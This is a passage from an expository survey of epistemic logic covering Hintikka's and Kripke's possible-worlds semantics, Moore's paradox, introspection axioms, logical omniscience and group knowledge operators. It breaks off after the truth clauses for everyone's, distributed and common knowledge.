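# Epistemic logic for many agents since Hintikka, and product constructions for knowledge, time and agents

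## Hintikka's logic of knowledge and belief and its possible-worlds models

Epistemic logic studies reasoning about knowledge and belief, and is used in philosophy, computer science and economics. It splits a sentence such as "Ann knows that it is raining" into the sentence "it is raining" and the operator "Ann knows that", which turns one sentence into another. Logicians write K_a p for "agent a knows that p" and B_a p for "agent a believes that p", where an agent is anything that holds information, such as a person or a program on a network. Since K_a p is itself a sentence, another operator can be put in front of it, so K_b K_a p means that b knows that a knows that p.

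Most epistemic logic is based on the idea that an agent knows that p when p holds in every situation that, given her information, could be the real one. Much later work keeps this idea and expands the set of situations by adding time, events or the agents themselves as further dimensions.

### From von Wright to Hintikka

The English philosopher Ralph Strode published a general system of rules for knowledge in 1387, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) describes a lively medieval debate on the subject. Modern epistemic logic grew out of papers from 1948 onwards, and its start is usually dated to the work that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951.

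Von Wright came to knowledge from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In *Deontic Logic*, a 1951 paper, he listed the "epistemic modes" alongside the necessary, the possible and the contingent. A proposition is verified if someone knows it to be true, falsified if someone knows it to be false, and otherwise undecided. He remarked that logicians had not yet done much with these notions. They behave much like necessity and possibility. A proposition and its negation cannot both be impossible, and similarly nobody can know both to be false. But von Wright also noticed a difference that logicians have had to deal with in every later system. A tautology, a sentence true by its logical form alone, is always necessary, but it may be a tautology without our knowing it.

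These early systems had axioms but no semantics, meaning no exact account of what makes K_a p true. Hendricks and Symons (2006) point out in *Where's the Bridge?* that this limited how useful the systems were to philosophers. Jaakko Hintikka, who had studied with von Wright, supplied one in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the first book on the subject.

### Model sets, alternatives and defensible statements

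Hintikka's basic device is the model set, a set of sentences that describes, perhaps only in part, a way things could be. To keep the description coherent, a model set that contains a sentence must not contain its negation. If it contains "A and B", it must contain both A and B, and if it contains "A or B", it must contain at least one of them. Similar conditions apply to negated sentences. A model set need not contain every sentence or its negation. Arló-Costa notes in a review of *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* that the set whose only member is an atomic sentence p is a model set, even in a language that has other atoms q and r.

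One description is not enough for talk about knowledge, because Ann's ignorance consists in there being other states of affairs that she cannot exclude. So Hintikka gathered model sets into a *model system* and added a relation of alternativeness for each agent. A set μ* is an alternative to μ for agent a when nothing in the state of affairs that μ* describes conflicts with what a knows in the state that μ describes. Three rules connect the operator with this relation:

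- If K_a p is in μ, then p is in μ.
- If K_a p is in μ, then K_a p is in every alternative to μ for a.
- If μ contains "for all a knows, it is possible that p", then at least one alternative to μ for a contains p.

The first two rules together put p into every alternative, which makes the idea about possibilities precise. Hintikka still held in 2007 that distinguishing scenarios compatible with what one knows from incompatible ones is enough for most of the subject (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*). The second rule also implies that whoever knows something knows that she knows it. This makes Hintikka's logic an epistemic reading of the modal system S4, one of several candidates for a logic of knowledge.

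Hintikka's alternativeness relation need not be symmetric. He reasoned that nothing I know rules out a state of affairs in which I know more than I do now, so that state is an alternative to my present one. My present state need not be an alternative to it, because the extra knowledge I have there may rule out something I now leave open.

Possible-worlds models do not determine which possibilities an agent may properly exclude. A sceptic will say that Ann cannot rule out being a brain in a vat, and so knows very little. Hintikka answered that whoever says "I know that p" proposes to disregard the possibility that more information would make him deny p. Hendricks and Symons conclude that deciding which possibilities are legitimate is the same task as defining knowledge. Epistemic logicians take the legitimate possibilities as given and work out what follows, which is one reason the logic was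 so easy to apply in fields where those possibilities are clear, such as the study of computer networks.

Hintikka used model systems to define *defensibility*, his replacement for consistency. A set of sentences is defensible if some model set in some model system contains all of them, and a sentence is *self-sustaining* if its negation is indefensible. He avoided the word "consistent" because an indefensible statement can still be true. Suppose a man says that he knows the axioms of geometry but does not know a certain theorem that follows from them. He may well be right, since people often miss consequences. But a critic can take him through the proof, and once he has followed it he can no longer maintain what he said, so his statement is indefensible. This distinction gave Hintikka a reply to von Wright's point about tautologies. In Hintikka's system "a knows every tautology" is self-sustaining,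 which means that a cannot persist in denying such knowledge, whatever is in a's mind at the moment. Later logicians mostly dropped this vocabulary but kept the rules, so they retained the idealisation without Hintikka's explanation of it.

### A truth that its speaker cannot believe

The book's best-known result concerns a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who observed in the 1940s that nobody can coherently assert "It is raining, but I do not believe it". The sentence is not a contradiction, because it can be raining without my believing it. Páez (2020), in *Moore's Paradox and the Logic of Belief*, lists the small changes that remove the oddity: "but *he* does not believe it", "but I *did* not believe it", "*suppose* that it is raining but I do not believe it". An ordinary contradiction, such as "it is raining and it is not raining", stays absurd under all these changes.

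Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two formulas. The first is the Moore sentence itself, p ∧ ¬B_a p, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". It is defensible because a model set that contains p and ¬B_a p, and has a single alternative containing ¬p, breaks no rule. In this model, p is true, but a does not believe it because a state of affairs without p is compatible with everything a believes.

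The other formula, B_a(p ∧ ¬B_a p), puts the Moore sentence inside a belief. For belief, the alternatives are the states compatible with what a believes. Since beliefs can be false, the rule that whatever a knows is true is replaced by a weaker one, which requires at least one alternative, in which all of a's beliefs are true. The derivation is as follows.

1. Suppose that a model set μ contains B_a(p ∧ ¬B_a p).
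2. Then μ has an alternative μ*, and μ* contains what a believes, namely p ∧ ¬B_a p. So μ* contains ¬B_a p.
3. Beliefs carry over to alternatives, just as knowledge does, so μ* also contains B_a(p ∧ ¬B_a p).
4. Because μ* contains ¬B_a p, it has an alternative μ** that contains ¬p.
5. By step 3, every alternative to μ* contains p ∧ ¬B_a p. So μ** contains p.
6. Now μ** contains both p and ¬p, which no model set may do. The supposition in step 1 was wrong.

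Hintikka calls the Moore sentence "necessarily *unbelievable* by the speaker". To explain why saying it aloud is absurd, he needed one premise from outside the logic, the ordinary presumption that speakers believe, or at least could believe, what they say. The derivation does not depend on the word "I" and holds for any agent a. The formula B_a(p ∧ ¬B_b p), with two different agents, is consistent, since Ann can believe that it is raining and that Bob does not believe it.

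The argument depends on step 3. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, gives a small example where that step fails. The example has two worlds, each the only alternative to the other, and p is true only in the second. An agent in the first world considers only the second possible, and in the second p is true and she does not believe it. So she believes the Moore sentence. She is wrong on both counts, since in the first world p is false and she does believe it. Yamada compares the standard axioms for belief and concludes that a Moore sentence becomes unbelievable only when beliefs are consistent and the agent believes that she has the beliefs she has.

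Páez weakens Hintikka's rule by requiring a belief to persist in at least one alternative rather than in all of them. If that alternative is chosen as μ* in step 2, the remaining steps still hold. He weakens the rule because Mary may believe that it is raining without having any belief about that belief, which Hintikka's rule makes impossible. The weaker rule allows this and still blocks the Moore sentence. Hintikka's explanation therefore works even without his full rule about believing that one believes, the part of his system that philosophers have found hardest to accept. The explanation fails in a logic as permissive as Yamada's example, where an agent can be mistaken about what she believes.

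The argument is simpler for knowledge. Suppose a knows that p ∧ ¬K_a p. Then she knows p. But whatever she knows is true, so she does not know p. This contradiction does not depend on any assumption about introspection. There are therefore truths that one agent cannot know but others can. Hintikka also considered the version addressed to a listener, "p, but you do not know that p". He observed that the listener may come to know that this *was* true, but that saying it makes it false. Holliday and Icard, who quote the remark, add that the formal question of how a statement changes what people know did not arise for him. Logicians took up that question only decades later.

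### Kripke's models

Nearly everyone now meets these ideas in the form developed by the American logician Saul Kripke. *Kripke's Modal Logic* (Antonelli 2018) recounts that the models in Kripke's first paper, of 1959, consisted of a set of complete assignments of truth values, with one marked as the actual world. A sentence was necessary if it was true under all of them. Kripke added a relation between worlds in his papers of 1963. Hintikka had presented closely similar results in seminars around Boston in 1958 and 1959, but the notes are lost, and it is unclear which of the two first had a full completeness proof. The gap was probably a few months. *The Genesis of Possible Worlds Semantics* (Copeland 2002) traces the semantics through some twenty authors, from Wittgenstein to Kripke, so priority is a matter of degree.

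Hintikka treated a world as a set of sentences, while Kripke used actual models, as Väänänen (2005) explains in *Hintikka, Jaakko (1929–)*. A world in Kripke's sense therefore settles every sentence of the language, whereas one of Hintikka's model sets can leave some undecided. Hintikka never liked the term "possible worlds". He called talk of them "a symptom of intellectual megalomania" and preferred "scenarios". That word fits most applications better, since a "world" may record only which side of a coin faces up.

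The language starts from a stock of atomic sentences, or atoms, and a stock of agents. Its grammar fits on one line:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | (φ ∧ φ) | K_a φ | B_a φ

Here p is any atom, a is any agent, and φ is any formula. The line means that every atom is a formula, and that negating a formula, joining two with "and", or putting a knowledge or belief operator in front of one gives another formula. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are abbreviations that use ¬ and ∧. We also abbreviate K_a φ ∨ K_a ¬φ as "a knows *whether* φ", which means that she knows φ is true or knows φ is false.

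A *Kripke model* M consists of three things: a non-empty set W of worlds; for each agent a, an accessibility relation R_a, which links a world to the worlds that a cannot rule out there; and a valuation V, which assigns to each atom the set of worlds where it is true. The worlds and relations without the valuation form a *frame*. (To treat knowledge and belief together, one gives each agent two relations; knowledge alone will do for now.) Truth is always truth at a world. Writing M, w ⊨ φ for "φ is true at world w of model M", the clauses are:

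- M, w ⊨ p exactly if w is in V(p);
- M, w ⊨ ¬φ exactly if φ is not true at w;
- M, w ⊨ φ ∧ ψ exactly if φ and ψ are both true at w;
- M, w ⊨ K_a φ exactly if M, v ⊨ φ for every world v to which R_a links w.

The last clause is Hintikka's idea with worlds in place of model sets. It also handles knowledge about knowledge without further definitions, since φ may itself contain operators, and one evaluates the innermost first.

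The properties of the relation R_a depend on how one understands knowledge. In computer science and economics, R_a usually links two worlds when agent a has the same information in both. Every world is then linked to itself, every link runs in both directions, and if one world is linked to a second and the second to a third, the first is also linked to the third. Hintikka's relation is one-way, and the two readings of knowledge lead to different axioms.

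### A coin under a cup

A coin lies heads up under a cup. Ann has looked under the cup. Bob has not, but he saw her look. A model of this situation needs only one atom, *heads*, and two worlds. The coin shows heads in u, the actual world, and tails in v.

```
      a, b                        a, b
       ↺                           ↺
  [ u: heads ] <------ b ------> [ v: tails ]
    (actual)
```

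The loops mean that neither agent can rule out the world they are in. The line in the middle is only for Bob, because Ann's information depends on which way the coin lies and his does not.

The formula K_a *heads* means that Ann knows that it is heads. It is true at u because Ann's relation leads from u only to u itself, where *heads* is true.

The formula ¬K_b heads means that Bob does not know that the coin shows heads. It is true at u because Bob's relation leads from u to both u and v, and *heads* is false at v. K_b ¬heads is also false at u, because *heads* is true at u, so Bob does not know whether the coin shows heads.

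The formula K_b(K_a heads ∨ K_a ¬heads) means that Bob knows that Ann knows whether it is heads. To evaluate it at u, we check the disjunction at both of Bob's worlds, u and v. At u, Ann knows that it is heads, so the first disjunct is true. At v, her relation leads only to v, so she knows that it is not heads, and the second disjunct is true. The disjunction is therefore true at both worlds, which makes the whole formula true at u.

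This last formula differs from K_b K_a heads, "Bob knows that Ann knows that it is heads", which is false because at v Ann does not know that it is heads.

| Formula | at u (heads) | at v (tails) |
|---|---|---|
| K_a heads | true | false |
| K_b heads | false | false |
| K_a heads ∨ K_a ¬heads | true | true |
| K_b(K_a heads ∨ K_a ¬heads) | true | true |
| K_b K_a heads | false | false |

The Moore sentence for knowledge, here "the coin shows heads and Bob does not know it", is true at u. Ann knows that this sentence is true, but Bob cannot know it.

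The two-world model assumes that Bob watched Ann. If she peeked while his back was turned, the model needs four worlds, one for each combination of heads or tails with Ann's having looked or not. Bob's relation links all four with one another. Ann's relation links every world to itself and also links the two worlds in which she has not looked to each other. In the actual world, the coin shows heads and Ann has looked, so she still knows that it is heads. But Bob now considers it possible that she has not looked, so he no longer knows that she knows whether it is heads. The two worlds in which the coin shows heads differ only in what Ann knows. Kripke's models of 1959 could not contain such a pair, because each world was itself an assignment of truth values. Separating worlds from the valuation lets a model distinguish situations that differ only in the agents' information.

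### Validity, proof and decision

A single model represents a single situation, but logic is concerned with what holds in all of them. A formula is *satisfiable* in a class of models if it is true at some world of some model in the class. It is *valid* if it is true at every world of every model in the class, or equivalently, if its negation is not satisfiable. Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek, in *Structures for Epistemic Logic*, compare three similar-looking formulas. K_b φ ∨ ¬K_b φ is valid because either Bob knows φ or he does not. K_b(φ ∨ ¬φ) is valid because φ ∨ ¬φ holds in every world. But K_b φ ∨ K_b ¬φ, "Bob knows whether φ", is not valid. The coin example is a counterexample, since Bob, in front of the cup, does not know which side of the coin is up.

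The second formula raises von Wright's worry again. In a Kripke model, every agent knows every tautology and everything that follows from what she knows. Arló-Costa argues that returning to Hintikka's partial descriptions would not be enough to avoid this, because the problem comes mainly from the truth clause, which relies on a relation between points, whether or not those points are complete worlds.

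An axiom system is *sound* for a class of models if every formula provable in it is valid in that class, and *complete* if every formula valid in that class is provable in it. Kripke's 1959 paper proved completeness for the system S5 with quantifiers and identity. He searched systematically for a countermodel by assuming that a formula is false somewhere, drawing out the consequences, and checking whether every branch ends in a contradiction. Hintikka's model sets can be used in the same way, and the six steps about the Moore sentence are a search of this kind that finds no countermodel.

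A logic is *decidable* if a mechanical procedure can determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula is valid. S4 and S5, as logics of one agent's knowledge at one moment, are both decidable, as von Wright stated in the 1950s paper *Interpretations of Modal Logic*.

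## Which axioms knowledge and belief should obey

Logicians disagree about several of the laws a logic of knowledge should have. Two disputed laws are that an agent who knows something always knows that she knows it, and that an agent who does not know something always knows that she does not. In Kripke models, each candidate law corresponds to a property of the accessibility relation, so people who disagree about a law can argue about the law itself or about which worlds an agent can rule out.

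### Axioms and accessibility relations

All the systems below contain the propositional tautologies and let us infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ. They also have the rule of *necessitation*: if φ is provable, then so is K_a φ. A system with these rules and axiom K is *normal*, and normal systems differ in their other axioms. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) relates the axioms to properties of R_a as follows.

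| Axiom | Formula | In words | Property of R_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ) | a can apply an implication she knows | none: K is valid in every frame |
| T | K_a φ → φ | what a knows is true | reflexive: every world leads to itself |
| D | K_a φ → ¬K_a ¬φ | a never knows both φ and its negation | serial: every world leads to some world |
| 4 | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | if a knows φ, she knows that she knows it (positive introspection) | transitive: if w leads to u and u leads to v, then w leads to v |
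| 5 | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | if a does not know φ, she knows that she does not (negative introspection) | Euclidean: if w leads to u and to v, then u leads to v |

Replacing K_a by B_a gives the corresponding axioms for belief.

An axiom *corresponds* to a property when it is valid in exactly those frames whose relation has that property. An axiom is valid in a frame when it is true at every world under every valuation. Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek illustrate correspondence with a proof for axiom 4 that they take from the logician Johan van Benthem.

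Suppose that R_a is transitive and that K_a φ is true at w. Let u be any world to which w leads, and v any world to which u leads. By transitivity w leads to v, so φ is true at v. Since v was arbitrary, K_a φ is true at u, and since u was arbitrary, K_a K_a φ is true at w.

For the converse, suppose that 4 is valid in the frame, that w leads to u and that u leads to v. We must show that w leads to v. Because 4 holds under every valuation, we can choose one that makes p true at exactly the worlds w leads to. Then K_a p is true at w. By 4, K_a K_a p is also true at w, so p is true at v. But p is true only at worlds w leads to, so w leads to v.

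The converse holds only if we can choose the valuation, so the correspondence concerns frames. In a single model, axiom 4 can hold even if the accessibility relation is not transitive, for example when every world is accessible from itself and all worlds agree on every atom.

The axioms are not independent. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (2025) contains a short derivation of 4 from T and 5:

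1. By T, if a knows that she does not know φ, then she does not know φ. Turned around, this gives K_a φ → ¬K_a ¬K_a φ.
2. An instance of 5 is ¬K_a ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a ¬K_a φ.
3. Axiom 5 turned around is ¬K_a ¬K_a φ → K_a φ. Since this is provable, a knows it by necessitation, and axiom K then gives K_a ¬K_a ¬K_a φ → K_a K_a φ.
4. Joining the three implications gives K_a φ → K_a K_a φ.

So anyone who accepts T and rejects positive introspection (4) must also reject negative introspection (5). But one can reject 5 and still accept 4, as Hintikka did.

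### S4, S5 and KD45

| System | Axioms | Relation | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | K, T, 4 | reflexive, transitive | Hintikka's logic of knowledge |
| S5 | K, T, 5 | reflexive, symmetric, transitive | knowledge in computer science and economics |
| KD45 | K, D, 4, 5 | serial, transitive, Euclidean | belief |

Each system is sound and complete for the models with the relation listed beside it. In S5 the relation divides the worlds into cells, and an agent knows whatever holds throughout the cell she is in. In the coin model, Ann has two cells of one world each, and Bob has one cell containing both worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists proposals for systems between S4 and S5: Franz von Kutschera argued for S4.4 in 1976, Wolfgang Lenzen for S4.2 in 1978 and Wiebe van der Hoek for S4.3 in 1993.

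For belief, KD45 replaces T with D, so an agent's beliefs may be false but never contradict one another. In a KD45 model, the worlds accessible from a given world are all accessible from themselves and one another, but the given world may not be among them. All the agent's beliefs are true at these accessible worlds. The formula B_a(B_a φ → φ) is therefore valid, which means she believes that whatever she believes is true, even if some of her beliefs are false.

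*The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) shows that KD45 completely axiomatises belief if believing φ means giving it probability 1 and the agent uses one fixed probability function. The set of worlds where such an agent has false beliefs has probability 0, so this reading still assumes that beliefs are very reliable.

*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes a course in which students add conditions on the relation one line at a time and see how the logic changes. The underlying development includes machine-checked proofs for all 15 logics in the standard "modal cube" and the 25 inclusions among them.

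### Knowing that one knows

Philosophers call positive introspection the KK principle. San, in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, counts Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Locke among its defenders.

Hintikka's defence is that whoever claims to know p commits herself to maintaining p whatever she may learn later. She therefore still knows p in all her alternatives, so she knows that she knows it. This argument does not rely on an inner sense by which people inspect their own minds. It works for a demanding kind of knowledge, which no further information could make a person give up.

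Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) contains the most influential argument against KK. The argument starts from a case of slightly inexact observation. Suppose Ann looks at a distant tree that is 600 inches tall. Her eyesight is not good enough to distinguish heights one inch apart, so if the tree is n + 1 inches tall, she does not know that it is not n inches tall. She has thought about her eyesight and knows that this holds for every n.

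1. Ann knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. By KK, she knows that she knows this.
3. She also knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, she would not know that it is not 0 inches tall.
4. Putting 2 and 3 together, she concludes, and so knows, that the tree is not 1 inch tall.
5. The same reasoning takes her from 1 inch to 2 inches and so on, until she "knows" that the tree is not 600 inches tall.

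But the tree is 600 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood. Williamson rejects KK and keeps the claim about Ann's eyesight, the *margin-for-error principle*.

KK fails in a Kripke model whose worlds are the possible heights in whole inches, where each height leads to itself and its immediate neighbours. This relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, since 600 leads to 601 and 601 leads to 602, but 600 does not lead to 602. At 600, Ann knows that the tree is at most 601 inches tall. At 601 she would not know this, because she could not rule out 602. So at 600 she does not know that she knows it. If KK held, anything she knew at one level she would know at every level. But at 600 she knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, knows that she knows it, and so on for 599 levels, but not for 600.

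Critics have mostly attacked the margin-for-error principle. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that it does not govern all inexact knowledge. The argument for it fails when the quantity has the same value in all nearby situations, leaving no close case in which the agent would be wrong. Srinivasan, in *Are We Luminous?*, defends the principle against the charge that it follows only from an implausible account of what makes knowledge safe from error. Ramachandran (2012), in *The KK-principle, margins for error, and safety*, rejects three arguments that KK fails even in the most favourable circumstances, and concludes that it should hold there, though it may fail for people in worse circumstances.

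In *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Das and Salow defend a weaker version of axiom 4, on which an agent who knows p is *in a position* to know that she knows it, even if she has not formed any thought about her own knowledge. They start from the idea that people find out what they think about p by considering p, without having to examine themselves.

Another defence of KK uses a relative of Moore's sentence, "It is raining, but I do not know whether I know that it is." If people may assert only what they know, this could sound wrong because nobody can know it. But San points out that this explanation supports only the weaker principle that whoever knows p cannot rule out that she knows that she knows it, or K_a p → ¬K_a ¬K_a K_a p.

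### The agent who wrongly thinks she knows

Negative introspection (axiom 5) has very few defenders in philosophy. Suppose Ann glances at a coin, takes it to show heads and is sure that she knows this, but it shows tails. Her belief is false, so she does not know that the coin shows heads. Axiom 5 requires her to know that she does not know it, but she thinks that she does.

In a small model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic*, negative introspection fails because an agent has a false belief. The model has a world v where p is true and a world w where p is false, and the agent's belief relation leads from both to v alone. She therefore believes p in both worlds. If knowledge is simply true belief, she knows p at v but not at w. At w she does not know that she lacks this knowledge, because she believes that she is in v. Making her knowledge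 relation symmetric, with links between v and w in both directions, restores negative introspection. But then she no longer knows p even at v, where her belief is true, because she cannot rule out w, where she has the same belief and it is false.

This strictness causes less trouble in computer science and game theory, where modellers usually assume that an agent has a complete overview of the possible situations and of her own information. The philosopher Vincent Hendricks calls this a closed-world assumption. For example, a program that has received no confirmation message can work out which situations are compatible with not having received one, so modellers don't have to ask whether it knows this or merely feels sure.

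Some recent models do not satisfy axiom 5, negative introspection. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) describes agents who may or may not know one another's strategies. Agent a's relation leads from a state only to states where she has at least as much of this information. The relation is therefore transitive, which makes positive introspection valid, but it need not be symmetric, so negative introspection can fail. This is close to Hintikka's view of alternatives as states in which the agent has learned more.

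San proves that two weak introspection principles, together with T and the rules for normal logics, imply the full principles 4 and 5. According to the weak principles, whoever knows φ *could* know that she knows it, and whoever does not know φ *could* know that she does not. They are attractive because many failures of introspection are due to inattention or lack of concepts, which are contingent. The proof uses a sentence similar to Moore's, "φ is true, but a does not know that she knows that she cannot rule φ out". If this sentence were true, the weak principles would make it possible for a to have contradictory knowledge. So φ always implies K_a K_a ¬K_a ¬φ, and 4 and 5 follow in a few lines. Anyone who rejects negative introspection must therefore reject at least one of the weak principles.

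### How belief collapses into knowledge

The agent who wrongly thinks she knows also causes trouble when one logic covers both knowledge and belief. Consider four assumptions:

- Knowledge obeys negative introspection, as in S5.
- Beliefs are consistent, which is D for belief.
- Whoever knows φ believes φ: K_a φ → B_a φ.
- Whoever believes φ believes that she knows φ: B_a φ → B_a K_a φ.

Together they imply that a knows everything she believes. Halpern, in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?*, traces the argument to Lenzen.

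1. Suppose that a believes p but does not know p.
2. By negative introspection, she knows that she does not know p.
3. Whatever she knows she believes, so she believes that she does not know p.
4. But she believes p, so she also believes that she knows p.
5. Steps 3 and 4 give her contradictory beliefs, which D forbids.

So B_a p implies K_a p. With the third assumption, belief and knowledge are the same, and because knowledge is true, nobody can have a false belief. Van der Hoek showed in 1993 that giving up any one of these assumptions is enough to keep belief and knowledge distinct.

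Several computer scientists give up the fourth assumption. Halpern favours this for applications because it makes situations easy to model. But it solves only part of the problem, because the first three assumptions still imply B_a K_a p → K_a p, as Frans Voorbraak pointed out in 1993. If a believes she knows p, she does know it, so Ann's mistake about the coin remains impossible.

Halpern also shows how to weaken the third assumption by requiring knowledge to imply belief only for sentences that do not mention knowledge or belief. His models have a set W of worlds compatible with the agent's information and a smaller set W′ of those worlds to which she gives all her probability. She knows what holds throughout W and believes what holds throughout W′. When a formula inside a belief operator mentions knowledge, Halpern evaluates it as if W′ were the whole set, so the agent believes that she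 knows whatever she believes.

Suppose p is false at u and true at v, W contains both worlds, and W′ contains only v. At u the agent falsely believes p and believes that she knows it. She also knows that she does not know p, but she does not believe this. This would be strange for a person but makes more sense for a program, where "knows" describes what its data establish and "believes" describes what it assumes. Halpern's defence is that the usual arguments for the third assumption cover only plain facts. He says it is far from clear what would justify a belief such as "I do not know p".

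The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2006) keeps the last three assumptions and gives up negative introspection for knowledge. He takes knowledge to obey S4 and adds that agents know what they believe and what they do not believe. Belief then becomes definable: B_a p is equivalent to ¬K_a ¬K_a p. To believe p is to be unable to rule out that one knows it. Both directions are short:

- If a believes p, she believes that she knows p. Her beliefs are consistent, so she does not believe that she does not know p. Since she believes whatever she knows, she does not know this either.
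- If a does not believe p, she knows that she does not. She also knows that knowing p would require believing it. So she knows that she does not know p.

Putting this definition into D for belief gives the axiom .2, ¬K_a ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a ¬φ. If a cannot rule out that she knows φ, then she knows that she cannot rule out φ. Adding .2 to S4 gives S4.2. The matching property is *confluence*, which means that if w leads to u and to v, then u and v lead to a common world.

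A model with two worlds can represent Ann's mistake. The coin shows tails at u and heads at v. At v, Ann considers only v possible, so she knows that the coin shows heads. At u, she considers both worlds possible. She therefore cannot rule out that she knows the coin shows heads, and by Stalnaker's definition she believes that it does. This belief is false at u, and she does not know that she lacks the knowledge. In S5, the same definition would again make belief collapse into knowledge, because the contrapositive of axiom 5 is ¬K_a ¬K_a p → K_a p.

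Stalnaker's account applies only to full conviction. Someone who says "I believe the shop is open, but I don't know" has a weaker kind of belief, for which the fourth assumption fails. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) objects that Stalnaker's principles are plausible only if one conflates what an agent knows with what she could come to know. It separates these notions and defines belief in terms of both. Stalnaker's system also relies on positive introspection (KK). *Knowledge, belief, normality, and introspection* compares two versions of the system that are equivalent with KK but not without it. Without KK, the logic of belief stays the same in one version, but in the other it is no longer normal and needs an infinite series of axioms to keep beliefs coherent. Anyone persuaded by Williamson therefore has to choose between definitions that Stalnaker could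 treat as the same.

### Knowing every consequence

None of these choices affects the problem of *logical omniscience*. An agent who knows every formula in a set Γ also knows every formula that follows logically from Γ. The truth clause for K_a guarantees this for any accessibility relation, so moving from S5 to S4 does not help. Rieger, in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, derives the same result for belief from the axioms. If q follows from p, then p → q is provable, so the agent believes p → q by necessitation, and by axiom K she believes q if she believes p.

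In standard epistemic logic, agents know every logical consequence of what they know, so anyone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win. Hintikka recognised this problem of logical omniscience in 1962 and responded with his notion of defensibility. Critics such as Roderick Chisholm objected that this calls a statement "indefensible" when the limitation belongs to the person. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) treats omniscience as a family of separate closure principles, such as closure under implication and closure under logical equivalence, and examines which of them carry over to ignorance. A revised logic can therefore drop some of these principles and keep others.

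In the 1970s Hintikka let the accessibility relation lead to "impossible possible worlds", where the usual truth clauses fail. At such a world the model assigns truth values to complex formulas directly, so p and p → q can be true while q is false. If a chess player cannot rule out such a world, she can know the rules without knowing what follows from them. Veikko Rantala's "urn models" of 1975 use a similar idea. With no restrictions on these worlds, hardly any law of knowledge holds. The modeller must add restrictions by hand, and each one restores some of the closure that the impossible worlds removed.

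**Awareness.** Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in 1987 to add a set of formulas of which each agent is aware at each world. *Logic of Awareness for Nested Knowledge* (Kubono 2024) explains that, in their approach, an agent *implicitly* knows what holds in all the worlds she cannot rule out, and *explicitly* knows the implicitly known sentences she is also aware of. Her explicit knowledge need not include every consequence of what she knows, since she may be unaware of some, but her implicit knowledge is still logically omniscient. And if awareness only means having a sentence in mind, the chess player who wonders whether White can force a win already explicitly knows the answer. To prevent this, awareness has to mean something closer to having worked the answer out, and the logic does not include any account of how she does that.

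With several agents, a model must also represent what each agent thinks the others are aware of. In Kubono's example, one shop owner is aware of a cheap new wholesaler and wrongly assumes that her rival is too. What she thinks he explicitly knows depends on the awareness she attributes to him. Kubono therefore gives a separate awareness set to each chain of agents, such as "what a believes b is aware of". *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) requires more for explicit knowledge than implicit knowledge and awareness together. Its explicit knowledge is not closed under implication or equivalence. The logic is still based on S5 and does little to address the objections to introspection.

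In justification logic, the formula t:φ means that t is a justification for φ. If s justifies φ → ψ and t justifies φ, then the combined term s·t justifies ψ. Long chains of reasoning therefore need long terms, and one can limit an agent by limiting the terms available to her. The drawback is that every step needs extra notation. If one drops the terms and counts an agent as knowing φ whenever *some* term justifies it, the agent is again logically omniscient, provided that every axiom has a justification.

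This approach has its own version of positive introspection, t:φ → !t:(t:φ), where !t is a justification for the claim that t justifies φ. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026), which uses a related logic to describe levels of understanding, adopts only a narrow form of the principle. An agent who understands at the first level why she knows φ also understands this at the second level, but the rule does not extend to higher levels or to other people's knowledge.

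## What groups know: everyone's, distributed and common knowledge

Ann's knowledge and Bob's can each satisfy S5 in the same Kripke model without any axiom connecting the two. But evaluating K_a K_b p means following Ann's links and then Bob's, so what Ann knows about Bob's knowledge can depend on worlds that she has ruled out.

Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, illustrate this with a game of three cards. Number the cards 1, 2 and 3. Ann and Bob take one each, and the third stays face down. Write 12 for the deal in which Ann holds card 1 and Bob holds card 2. Each player sees only one card, so Ann's relation links deals with the same first digit and Bob's links deals with the same second digit. Leaving out the loops, the six deals form a ring:

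```
12 --a-- 13 --b-- 23 --a-- 21 --b-- 31 --a-- 32 --b-- (back to 12)
```

Suppose the actual deal is 12. Ann holds card 1, so she knows that the deal is not 23, but we must still include 23 in the model. Ann cannot rule out 13, and in 13 Bob could not rule out 23. This is part of why Ann knows that Bob does not know her card. If we deleted 23, Bob would know her card at 13, so Ann could no longer be sure that he does not know it.

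### Three operators for groups

Every driver may know that red means "stop" and still not feel safe, because she may doubt that the other drivers know it. To describe such cases, logicians add three operators for a group G of agents. E_G φ means that everyone in G knows φ. D_G φ means that φ is *distributed knowledge*, which follows from the members' information taken together. C_G φ means that φ is *common knowledge*: everyone in G knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The truth clauses are:

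- M, w ⊨ E_G φ exactly if M, w ⊨ K_a φ for every agent a in G;
- M, w ⊨ D_G φ exactly if M, v ⊨ φ for every world v to which the relations of *all* the agents in G link w;
- M, w ⊨ C_G φ exactly if M, v ⊨ φ for every world v that one can reach from w by a chain of one or more links, each belonging to *some* agent in G.

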